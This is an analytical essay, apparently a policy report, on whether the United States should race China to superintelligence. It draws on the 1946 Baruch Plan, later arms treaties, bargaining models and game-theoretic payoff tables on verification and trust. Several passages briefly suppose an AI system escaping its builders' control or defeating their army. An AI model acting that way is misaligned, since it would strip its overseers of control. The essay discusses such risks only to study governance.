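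A rule set in advance for which test results would halt training would be harder to set aside than a decision left to the last few months. Pachocki wants governments to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory for continued development, with outside auditors or public agencies enforcing them. A government could adopt such a rule in the middle of a sprint, but it would have to accept beforehand that it might have to stop because of its own test results while its rival kept going.

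## What terms overwhelming strength can win

Even if the United States reached powerful AI first, avoided a war on the way and kept control of what it had built, it would still need an agreement that China would sign and keep. The United States has been in a similar position once before, from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. During that time it proposed putting atomic energy under international control.

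### The American offer of 1946

Even before Hiroshima, American officials wondered what they might gain from the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the Soviet Union might liberalise its government in return for information about the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think he completely misunderstood what Soviet leaders wanted. Stimson's idea resembles Amodei's hope of trading a share of AI's benefits for support for democracy. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a hard line with Moscow until he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. He then sought an agreement, and in December 1945 Stalin accepted a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

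Byrnes asked a committee to draft a proposal. Its leaders were his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the writing. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 assumed that inspectors alone could never stop a country from making bombs. It proposed that a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and run all work that could lead to a weapon. Countries could build their own power stations, using fuel the authority had treated to make it useless for bombs. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

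The United States would hand over its plants, materials and bombs in phases, with the bombs last, and the report set no date for it to stop making bombs. The report also relied heavily on the treated fuel, which other scientists soon criticised as impractical. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme depended more on openness and cooperation between Washington and Moscow than on immediate punishment.

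President Truman wanted a negotiator whom Congress would trust and chose Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street financier. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson's committee and rewrote the proposal. On 14 June 1946, he told the UN commission that it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

Baruch cut back the authority's role and left mining and refining to private companies. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable.

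Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought this sequence would look absurd from Moscow. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, because America did not know how far Soviet scientists had got or how much uranium they had. Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away halfway through with the information and all of its bombs.

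Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented his own plan five days after Baruch's speech.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What happens first | A survey of Soviet resources | Every country bans atomic weapons |
| When America gives up its bombs | In the last stage | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who controls atomic work | An international authority manages the dangerous part and inspects or licenses the rest | Governments, with a UN committee checking that they keep the treaty |
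| Who punishes violators | The other countries, with no veto | Each government, under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Neither government could accept the other's order of steps. Historians believe that Moscow never expected Washington to accept its plan, and Zaidi and Dafoe think American officials had also lost any hope they had for theirs by mid-1946. Both sides kept talking for propaganda, and the Soviets also hoped to learn about the American programme. That December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

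Both countries kept working on bombs throughout. Soviet scientists tested their first in August 1949, surprising most American intelligence officers and military planners. Only a year earlier, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had written that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. The United States responded by testing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1955. The two countries' combined stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

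### Why it failed

Some of the blame belongs to the terms and to Baruch, who wrote them. Truman picked him to please Congress and soon regretted it. Baruch made so much of the veto in public that he could hardly compromise on it later. Wallace and Acheson both saw that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it even if it cast a veto.

Other historians doubt that better terms would have helped, because Stalin would have refused them. After August 1945 he was committed to building a bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race, and wanted no foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American one.

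A third explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure depends less on personalities. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets to the American air force. The Soviet Union would have had to expose its plants to a country that still had bombs, when some American generals openly favoured a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail, and that clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have saved it.

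If Stalin would have refused any offer, his refusal supports the view that a rival will not agree to limits in advance. But it does not support building first, because the United States made its offer after it had built the bomb first.

A supporter of that plan could answer that America was never really strong enough. At the start of 1946 it had about seven bombs. Even its planners did not know this, and one war plan that January assumed 196. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. Stalin thought a larger army could make up for the American bombs until he had his own. A country with superintelligence might have far more to threaten with.

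Some Americans wanted to use their atomic monopoly as a threat. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, also argued for threatening war while only the United States had the bomb. But the American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home, and Truman took that into account.

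America's atomic monopoly also made a settlement harder. Many American officials were certain that it would last for years and that America could stay ahead afterwards, so they saw little reason to offer more. Stalin saw it as a reason to hurry. With a seven-month lead in AI, American officials today could be just as overconfident, and Chinese officials could decide to hurry as Stalin did.

### The agreements of 1972 and 1987

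The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a better example of negotiating from strength than the Baruch Plan. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American suggestion that both countries limit their defences against missiles. Two years later the US Senate approved a missile defence system by a single vote, which gave President Nixon's negotiators something to trade. The treaty, signed in Moscow in May 1972, limited each country to 200 interceptors. A second agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

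By then the two countries were roughly equal. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers for land-based long-range missiles, and the United States had 1,054. But America had about twice as many long-range warheads, because it had learned to put several on one missile. Either country could have destroyed the other even after a surprise attack. The agreements did not shrink either arsenal, though *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, credits the talks with preparing the way for later cuts. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan* as American negotiators prepared for the next round of talks, hoping they could learn from the failure of 1946.

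The 1987 treaty is the best evidence that strength can win good terms. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy SS-20 missiles, which could hit cities anywhere in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles there and to offer talks at the same time. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived, but returned in 1985. Two years later Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished every American and Soviet ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. The Soviet Union also let American inspectors take up permanent posts outside one of its missile factories.

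Moscow would probably not have given up the SS-20s if NATO had had nothing to trade for them. Gorbachev also mattered, since he wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West. But the United States, which had won nothing in 1946 as the only country with the bomb, was not stronger overall when it won inspections and unequal cuts in 1987. The Soviet Union by then had a much larger nuclear stockpile and could have destroyed it.

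In both successful cases, America built a weapon and then limited it or gave it up. Neither side had to depend on the other's goodwill afterwards, because each kept enough nuclear weapons to protect itself. Supporters of building first imagine a winner that keeps its advantage and asks the loser to accept it, which is much closer to what Baruch proposed. Zaidi and Dafoe list equality in both nuclear and conventional forces among the very different circumstances in which international control might have worked in the 1940s. Such equality would have made an even trade easier to find.

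### Where the comparison with AI breaks

China today is stronger than the Soviet Union was in 1946. It has nuclear weapons, and its AI is months behind America's. A negotiator in Washington would therefore have less of a monopoly than Baruch had, unless the sprint created one.

The US government also owned everything that Baruch offered to hand over, whereas private companies own the most capable AI and work far more openly than atomic scientists did. A president who promised China access to American models, or a limit on them, would need the companies to agree or a law requiring them to comply.

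Aschenbrenner points out that extra warheads gained the superpowers little once each had thousands, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, by Horowitz and Kahn in AI Frontiers, argues that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, and that even an old bomb changes how others treat it, whereas the value of AI rises continuously. China and the United States would therefore find it harder to agree on how much AI is enough for each of them.

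People in 1946 had also seen, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, what they were trying to prevent, whereas the danger of losing control of AI is harder to picture. But an agreement may be easier today, because the United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than Washington and Beijing do now.

The RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) limits the comparison to AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes great resources to build, and depends on physical equipment that others can monitor. The largest data centres fit this description, but a model that anyone can download does not.

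An AI-armed winner could still differ from the America of 1946 by having an advantage so decisive that it could impose terms without China's agreement. Those terms would last only as long as the advantage did, and the winner would have to keep enforcing them against a country of 1.4 billion people.

### Promises the winner could break

Any weaker country would therefore ask what would hold the winner to its word, which is the commitment problem again. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, the five countries that then had nuclear weapons agreed to give them up eventually, without setting a date, and nearly sixty years later they still have them.

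In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that both sides would want to keep without anyone to enforce it. They name it after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not making bombs. In their model, two countries race towards a breakthrough, and one is ahead by some number of discoveries. Each round, both countries decide whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms them both. Ordinary discoveries are profitable, and each is worth twice as much to the leader while the other country lacks it. Nobody knows which discovery will be the breakthrough. When a country makes it, the game ends, with a lasting benefit for that country and a lasting loss for the other.

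Under the bargain, the lagging country does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives its rival an older one, so the gap never changes. If either country breaks the deal, they race for the rest of the game. The leader is guaranteed to reach the breakthrough first, and its rival gets useful technology without doing the research. There are also fewer accidents, because only one country is experimenting.

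In Stafford and Trager's example, each round of research has a 40% chance of a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so the deal would last 25 rounds on average. The harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it.

| Gap, in discoveries | Does the leader keep the deal? | Does the country behind keep it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No, it thinks it can overtake | Race |
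| 2 | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | No, it no longer fears the rival | Yes | Race |

The leader shares its discoveries only because its rival could start racing again and might win. Once the gap is wide enough, the leader stops sharing because it would do better to keep its discoveries. The arrangement also fails when the gap is very small, because the country behind has too good a chance of winning to stay out of the race.

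A bargain can be easier to reach when losing the race would do more harm. When Stafford and Trager made losing a quarter as harmful, the leader had less to fear from a race and stopped sharing, however large or small its lead.

The bargain requires a medium-sized gap only under certain conditions. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a country far enough behind gives up whether or not anyone shares with it. If accidents are harmful enough, even a leader far in front will share, to stop its rival from experimenting. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the bargain fails whatever the size of the gap.

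AI already pays well enough that Chinese companies would keep working on it even if they had no hope of being first. A wide American lead would therefore be unlikely to make China drop out, and it could remove Washington's reason to offer anything. That counts against the plan to win first and be generous later. But the model also supports having some lead, because a nearly level rival would refuse the bargain. We can't use the model to judge whether a seven-month lead is too small or too large, because nobody knows how to convert months into the model's discoveries.

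Sharing knowledge can also work where payment fails. Suppose the leader paid its rival to stay out of the race. The gap between them would grow with every discovery until the leader could safely stop paying. The rival could foresee this and would start racing just before then. The leader would expect that and stop paying a little earlier, so the rival would start earlier still, and the bargain could unravel back to the beginning. Sharing knowledge can prevent this by keeping the rival close enough to be a threat. Amodei's offer of AI's benefits is probably more like a payment, because medicines and cheap AI services would help a country without teaching it to build the next model.

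China is also already getting some of this knowledge without promising anything in return, because its laboratories learn from American models by distillation. Washington would have to stop giving so much of it away before it could trade it for Chinese restraint, which is a good argument for tighter controls.

Stafford and Trager's real example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the superpowers rewrote the treaty to promise them help with civilian nuclear energy. Several of them could have built a bomb within a few years, which gave the superpowers a reason to make concessions. Most of the others were further behind and had more use for power stations. About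 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

Other scholars doubt that the trade was so important. Some countries did not build nuclear weapons because an ally protected them, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek a bomb. The treaty was also an agreement between two superpowers and weaker countries, so it doesn't show whether a superpower would accept the weaker position. The Soviet Union refused to do so in 1946.

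### After the breakthrough

The model ends at the breakthrough, so it doesn't cover how the winner would behave afterwards. By then, the trailing country has agreed to lose the race and can no longer threaten to resume it. If winning brought a decisive advantage, a trailing country that understood this would want protection that still worked after its defeat.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report offered a kind of insurance by spreading the authority's plants over several countries. The equivalent for AI would be to keep large amounts of computing power, and perhaps copies of the strongest models, on both sides. The United States would then give up much of what it had raced to gain. It might agree to this while it still feared losing, but it is hard to see why it would after winning.

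Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI could let countries make commitments they cannot go back on, for example if a government handed the decision to a system it could not overrule. The same ability would make threats more believable, so a winner could use it to frighten the loser as easily as to reassure it. Delaney suggests AI that would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. This could be one such commitment, but the loser would have to check the system before the winner was too strong to care.

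In *Coercive Cooperation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes using pressure to make both countries secure rather than to win concessions. Whichever country first realises that both could be secure would press the other to accept an arrangement that protects them both, based on AI-designed defences and verification that doesn't rely on trust. The other country would be welcome to apply similar pressure in return. Drexler roughly values the outcome at 95 for each country if both choose defence, and at 100 for the winner and −100 for the loser if one dominates the other. If both try for dominance, either could end up anywhere between −100 and 100.

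On these figures, a country would need a better than 97.5% chance of winning before a bid for dominance was worth more than mutual defence. The threshold is that high almost entirely because Drexler assumes that dominating a rival is barely better than being safe beside it. A leader who cared a great deal about ending Communist rule in China would choose other numbers. The defences needed for mutual defence also do not exist yet, and Drexler accepts that most governments do not believe they are possible.

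Drexler also uses the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threatening to punish a rival and warning it about something that will happen anyway. "We will ruin you if you refuse" is a threat, while "If we both keep racing, either of us may be ruined" is a warning, which a rival can accept without losing face. A warning works only while both sides share the danger, so a country that has already won the race can only make threats.

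That is a reason to make the offer early. A country that is ahead but not yet safe can still give its rival a veto, a share of the computing power or the means to restart, and can get something in return. Aschenbrenner, however, would have the country wait at that stage until the outcome was clear.

### Who would hold the power at home

Even if China accepted a settlement, it would still be unclear who in America would hold the power. Katzke and Futerman argue that any AI strong enough to give a country power over its rivals would give the people who controlled it the same kind of power over their own country. They expect a race to make this worse, because the government would build the system fast and in secret, with no chance for the public to object. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, which they say would protect the world from foreign dictators but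 give someone in Washington the means to become one.

Some of this happened on a small scale during the atomic monopoly. Roosevelt and Churchill had made a secret agreement on atomic cooperation that even Truman did not know about when he became president. Secrecy kept the air force from finding out how many bombs it could use. A congressional committee called the physicist Edward Condon, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, one of the weakest links in atomic security. The Justice Department considered prosecuting Leo Szilard, who had lobbied for the bomb programme in 1939, for publishing an open letter to Stalin calling for international control. The FBI collected more than 1,500 pages on Albert Einstein.

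American democracy also did fairly well. Scientists lobbied and spoke to the press despite the suspicion around them. In August 1946 Congress created a civilian commission to run atomic energy, against the wishes of people who wanted more military control. When generals and well-known writers called for an attack on the Soviet Union, the government, which had to face voters, did not launch one.

It is less clear whether those checks would survive AI. Truman could not have fought another war without millions of people willing to take part, and their reluctance limited him. The dictator in Aschenbrenner's scenario no longer needs soldiers or police who might refuse orders, but an elected president with the same machines wouldn't need them either. The checks in 1946 also had time to work. Congress argued for about ten months over who should run atomic energy, and a government trying to stay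 seven months ahead of China might not want to wait that long.

Supporters of building first reply that an authoritarian winner would be worse. China has no free elections, opposition parties or independent courts through which people could take power back from whoever held it. The United States would have them, though they might fail. This is a strong argument if one of the two governments is certain to win everything, and even someone who accepts every danger Katzke and Futerman describe could then prefer an American victory.

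The argument for preferring an American victory to a rival's doesn't show that either side has to win. If neither gained a decisive advantage, each would have to live with the other's existence, and Americans would not have to trust a small group of officials or company heads with unlimited power. The argument also gets weaker the more the United States relies on secrecy and quick decisions by a few people to win, because those methods erode the democracy that distinguishes it from its rival.

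A government that wanted to keep that difference would have to limit its own use of AI at home before the system was ready. Its courts and legislators would need to understand the system well enough to enforce those limits, and a sprint to build it would give them little time to learn.

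## When cooperation makes a sprint destabilising

Supporters of building first can accept most of these dangers and still recommend a sprint. They can argue that if China is going to race whatever America does, the risks of war and accident will come anyway, and America may as well try to win. Critics answer that China's choice depends partly on America's, so an American sprint could start a race that might not otherwise happen.

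The critics accept a sprint if cooperation is impossible. Much therefore depends on what counts as possible, which both sides tend to leave vague.

### What would make cooperation possible

Cooperation between two rivals needs three things at once. Both must prefer a world where neither sprints to one where both do. Each must be able to check whether the other is holding back. And neither can stand to gain from breakout, even when it is sure the other is keeping its word.

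Rivals can easily meet some of these conditions but not others. Suppose a secret six-month effort would be enough to win for good, and inspectors would need eight months to notice it. Both governments might sincerely want restraint and admit the inspectors, but the agreement would still fail because either could cheat and win before being caught. If neither would gain by cheating but neither could see what the other was doing, each might still race out of fear.

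### A worked example

The table gives America's payoff for each combination of choices. China's payoffs are the mirror image.

| | China restrains | China sprints |
|---|---|---|
| America restrains | 4 | 0 |
| America sprints | 3 | 1 |

Mutual restraint is best for both countries. A country that sprints alone probably wins, but it also risks an accident or an attack, so its payoff is 3. If both sprint, both face those risks and neither is sure of winning. A country that restrains itself while its rival sprints gets nothing.

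America has to choose without knowing what China will do. If q is the chance that China restrains, restraint is worth 4q to America and a sprint is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. These are equal when q is one half, so America should restrain if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. China faces the same calculation, using its own estimate of the chance that America restrains.

Now suppose America would get early warning of a Chinese sprint and could start its own in time to limit the damage. America's payoff for restraining while China sprints rises from 0 to 0.8, and restraint becomes the better choice once q reaches one sixth. China is no more trustworthy than before, but America loses less if it trusts China wrongly.

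Early warning isn't enough if sprinting alone is better than mutual restraint. If the payoff for sprinting alone rises from 3 to 5, above the 4 for mutual restraint, a sprint is worth 1 + 4q, while restraint without early warning is worth 4q. America then does better by sprinting, however confident it is that China will hold back. Early warning narrows the gap but doesn't close it, so verification must also reduce the gain from cheating.

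It can do so if the other country finds out soon enough to catch up. Let d be the chance of that, and suppose a breakout caught in time leaves both countries sprinting, with a payoff of 1 each. The cheater's expected payoff then falls from 5 to 5 − 4d, and its victim's rises from 0 to d. Restraint is at least as good as sprinting if q is at least (1 − d)/(3d).

| Chance of catching a breakout in time | Restraint pays if the rival's chance of restraining is at least |
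|---|---|
| Under 25% | No level of trust is enough |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 14% |
| 90% | 4% |

If inspectors caught half of all breakouts in time, restraint would make sense even for a country that thought its rival twice as likely to cheat as to comply, but inspectors who caught only one in five would achieve nothing.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

When sprinting alone has a payoff of 3, game theorists call the game a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing.

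When the payoff for sprinting alone is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard example, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

In a prisoner's dilemma, China would have sprinted anyway, so an American sprint does not cause the race, although it might still provoke an attack. In a trust dilemma, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. An American sprint can then be destabilising, by moving both countries from restraint to racing, which is worse for both. But the countries are not guaranteed to start with restraint, and two sensible governments that distrust each other will race.

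Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from one game to the other in four steps. They start with the payoffs as they think supporters of racing see them, then change one number at a time. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter, so the last column is a rough guide.

| Step | Both restrain | Sprint alone | Restrain alone | Both sprint | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
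| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | None is enough |
| A race brings more risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | None is enough |
| Winning brings less power than expected | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Certainty |
| Cooperation makes AI safer | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

The first two rows show that making a shared race deadlier, the danger critics of racing spend much of their effort on, doesn't make restraint the better choice. A country that expects its rival to hold back still gains by sprinting. Restraint becomes sensible only when sprinting alone looks worse than holding back together, either because a lone sprinter also faces serious danger or because cooperation is worth more.

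A supporter of building first would dispute the payoff of 3 for a lone American sprint. Aschenbrenner thinks that a country far enough ahead could slow down and make its systems safe, so he would set that payoff much higher.

Some people would reject both games because they think racing is better for everyone, which game theorists call a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a game that looks like a deadlock at first. In each round, two developers earn 2 each if both take the unsafe option and 1 each if both play safe. Over the whole race, they earn 68 each if both play unsafe and 59 each if both play safe, before counting the chance of a disaster that wipes out an unsafe player's winnings. Once that chance passes about 13%, both would have done better to play safe. A government that puts the risk of disaster well below 13% has no reason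 to want a treaty, however good the inspectors are.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a trust dilemma, and which one the firms end up with depends on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

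Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should conclude that the game is a trust dilemma. They grant their opponents that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

If a government understands that its rival will soon gain a decisive advantage, it has a strong reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid that risk, and each undermines the plan. If China hasn't understood what superintelligence means, America has no Chinese sprint to beat. America might hide its project, but data centres, electricity use and supply chains are hard to hide. If China holds off because it thinks it can win, the race is close and America has no spare time for safety.

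The same assumptions make an accident more likely. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. That speed leaves researchers little time to learn how to control the AI. An accident would also be worse, because a system able to defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it.

Their payoffs reflect these dangers. Mutual restraint is worth 10, sprinting alone 2, mutual sprinting 1 and restraining alone 0, so a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They also suggest that a treaty would hardly need enforcement, since a government that trusted its rival to be rational would have no reason to cheat.

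That last step assumes too much. A rational government will sprint if it thinks its rival is about to, so each must believe both that the other is rational and that the other doesn't expect it to sprint. The gap between 10 and 2 is also an assumption, and their opponents would dispute it first.

They also treat a rival's ignorance as permanent. A supporter of building first could propose to sprint while Chinese leaders are still sceptical and finish before they change their minds. This would be risky, because Beijing would have more to notice as America got closer, but it is a coherent reason to sprint even if China isn't racing.

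The argument works best against Aschenbrenner, who accepts both assumptions. Anthropic expects a long contest with no final winner, so it can consistently want a large lead without expecting China to fight over it. But if the lead is worth less, there is less reason to accept extra danger to win it.

### Weighing the prize against the danger

A bigger prize makes sprinting more tempting, and Katzke and Futerman add that it also makes it more dangerous. The game depends on which effect is larger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, gives a formula for comparing them.

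In the model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

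A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. Being first is worth A − B more than being second, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, both countries can stay at the baseline pace and neither will regret it. Despite the title of their report, Abraham and colleagues do not claim to know which case holds.

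Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that stays careful while its rival accelerates has a 20% chance of winning. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows what happens as the shared cost rises.

| Shared cost | Both careful | Accelerate alone | Careful alone | Both accelerate | Trust needed for restraint |
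|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 | None is enough |
| 30 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 30 | 80% |
| 60 | 60 | 24 | −24 | 0 | 40% |

The trust needed is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared cost, which is 24/30 in the second row and 24/60 in the third. In a race that has only just become a trust dilemma, each side still needs to be nearly certain that the other will not accelerate, and two hostile governments are unlikely to have that certainty.

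Governments can change the other numbers too. If early warning let the careful country keep a 40% chance of winning, the gain from accelerating would fall from 24 to 8. If the countries also agreed to share the benefits, so that coming second was worth 60, the gain would fall to 4. Then even a shared loss of 10 would make restraint sensible at 40% trust.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and both countries accelerate for good once either cheats. A cheater gets a head start of only one round, worth a tenth as much as in the one-off game, or 2.4. A shared cost of 10 would keep both countries careful, whereas that game needed more than 24. But each country must detect the other's cheating within a round.

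Ordinary profits can undo this agreement. It would collapse if accelerating together earned each country just 1 more per round than being careful together, a hundredth of the value of being first. AGI would arrive in the tenth round on average, so the profits would add up before the countries faced the danger. AI already earns enough to make this a serious problem, so an agreement should probably leave profitable, less dangerous uses of AI alone.

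The model assumes that both countries see the same risks. If China put the shared cost at 60 and America put it at 10, America would accelerate whatever China did. China would foresee this and accelerate too, despite its own fears, so the government less worried about disaster would decide the outcome for both. Abraham and colleagues therefore expect countries to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the global risks. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, finds that adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

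In the model by Roussel and colleagues, governments also have more reason to pause when they are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence, because neither side can count on winning. Confidence that superintelligence is close encourages racing, and people who call for a sprint usually try to create that confidence.

### Provoking a race that has not begun

America's behaviour affects China's intentions, but all these calculations treat those intentions as a fixed probability. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either Chinese domination or a Chinese loss of control. It considers all three outcomes equally bad, so it builds.

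The government should ask where the 20% comes from. If Chinese leaders would build mainly because they feared an American project, holding back and letting them verify that it had might reduce the figure to 5%, which would make building the more dangerous choice. The calculation also leaves out the chance that building provokes a war.

Rendall and colleagues argue against an American sprint on the grounds that China does not yet seem bent on reaching superintelligence first, but American talk of a race could convince it that it has to. America would then needlessly risk losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of AI along with everyone else. They add that technology companies do much of the lobbying behind the race story, and compare these companies with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to gain from rivalry.

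The worked example shows how this could happen between governments that both prefer restraint. Suppose each will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same, and each currently puts the chance at 60%. Both hold back. Then Washington announces a Manhattan Project for AI, perhaps mainly to impress Congress, and Beijing lowers its estimate to 40%. Beijing starts a sprint, which American officials take as confirmation that they were right.

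Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They think racing makes an opponent more likely to race, and that a country that holds back can still use diplomacy or deterrence if its rival starts racing. They take no position on what America should do if China were certain to race, because they don't think any country's choice is that fixed.

Supporters of building first can fairly reply that American restraint might reassure Beijing, but might also look like a chance to get ahead. In the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call subversion, the leader pauses and a rival that doesn't fear disaster enough tries to overtake it.

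The thesis that America would start the race therefore depends on disputed evidence about Chinese intentions. Even so, the usual argument for a sprint is incomplete, because proving that China would race after an American sprint doesn't prove that it would race without one.

### A rival that hides its sprint

China's public behaviour might also be misleading. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argues that this is where AI differs most from nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, and its rivals can build their own to deter it. But for people who fear superintelligence, building it and using it are the same act. If China built it in secret, kept control of it and switched it on, America would have no time to build its own.

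Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes a slower pace harder to sustain, which supports this worry. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Beijing has the same reason to worry about the models that American companies use only internally.

Imperfect checks can still help. Suppose America thinks there is only a 40% chance that China is showing restraint, and its intelligence services would have a 60% chance of exposing a hidden sprint. If they find nothing, America's estimate rises to about 63%, enough to justify restraint in the worked example. If they had only a 20% chance of exposing a sprint, finding nothing would raise the estimate to 45%, which is not enough. Finding nothing is therefore of little use unless America has a good idea of how likely its services were to miss a sprint.

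Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which rivals can already see. They also think it would look different from ordinary commercial AI. This second claim is doubtful, because companies use the same chips to train models for customers and to automate their own research. An inspector might easily find a data centre and still not know what it was being used for. Katzke and Futerman accept that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power.

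The possibility of a hidden sprint is also hard to use as an argument for building first. If China could hide a sprint, America could not tell how far ahead it was, so it would not know when its lead was large enough to slow down. If neither country could hide one, the main objection to an agreement would be much weaker.

### The cost of trusting wrongly

The other strong reply is that restraint is too harmful if America is wrong. Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of an AI disaster is well above 50%, because otherwise a country is better off building first than risking defeat.

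*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, answers Ash with another simple model. In this model, nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence. If one country builds it, that country either keeps control and wins or loses control and ruins everyone. A country that trusts its rival to pause should also pause if the danger of ruin outweighs the chance of winning. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, the country should pause once the chance of ruin passes 10%. If ruin is 99 times as bad, it should pause once the chance passes 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is right only if ruin is no worse than winning is good.

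The post is right that the badness of losing to a rival doesn't enter this calculation, though that answers only half of Ash's worry. How bad losing is cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it affects how much a country must trust its rival before pausing is wise. The table uses the post's model, with ruin nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Trust needed if losing is as bad as winning is good | Trust needed if losing is five times as bad |
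|---|---|---|
| 5% | None is enough | None is enough |
| 10% | Certainty | Certainty |
| 15% | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | 26% | 51% |

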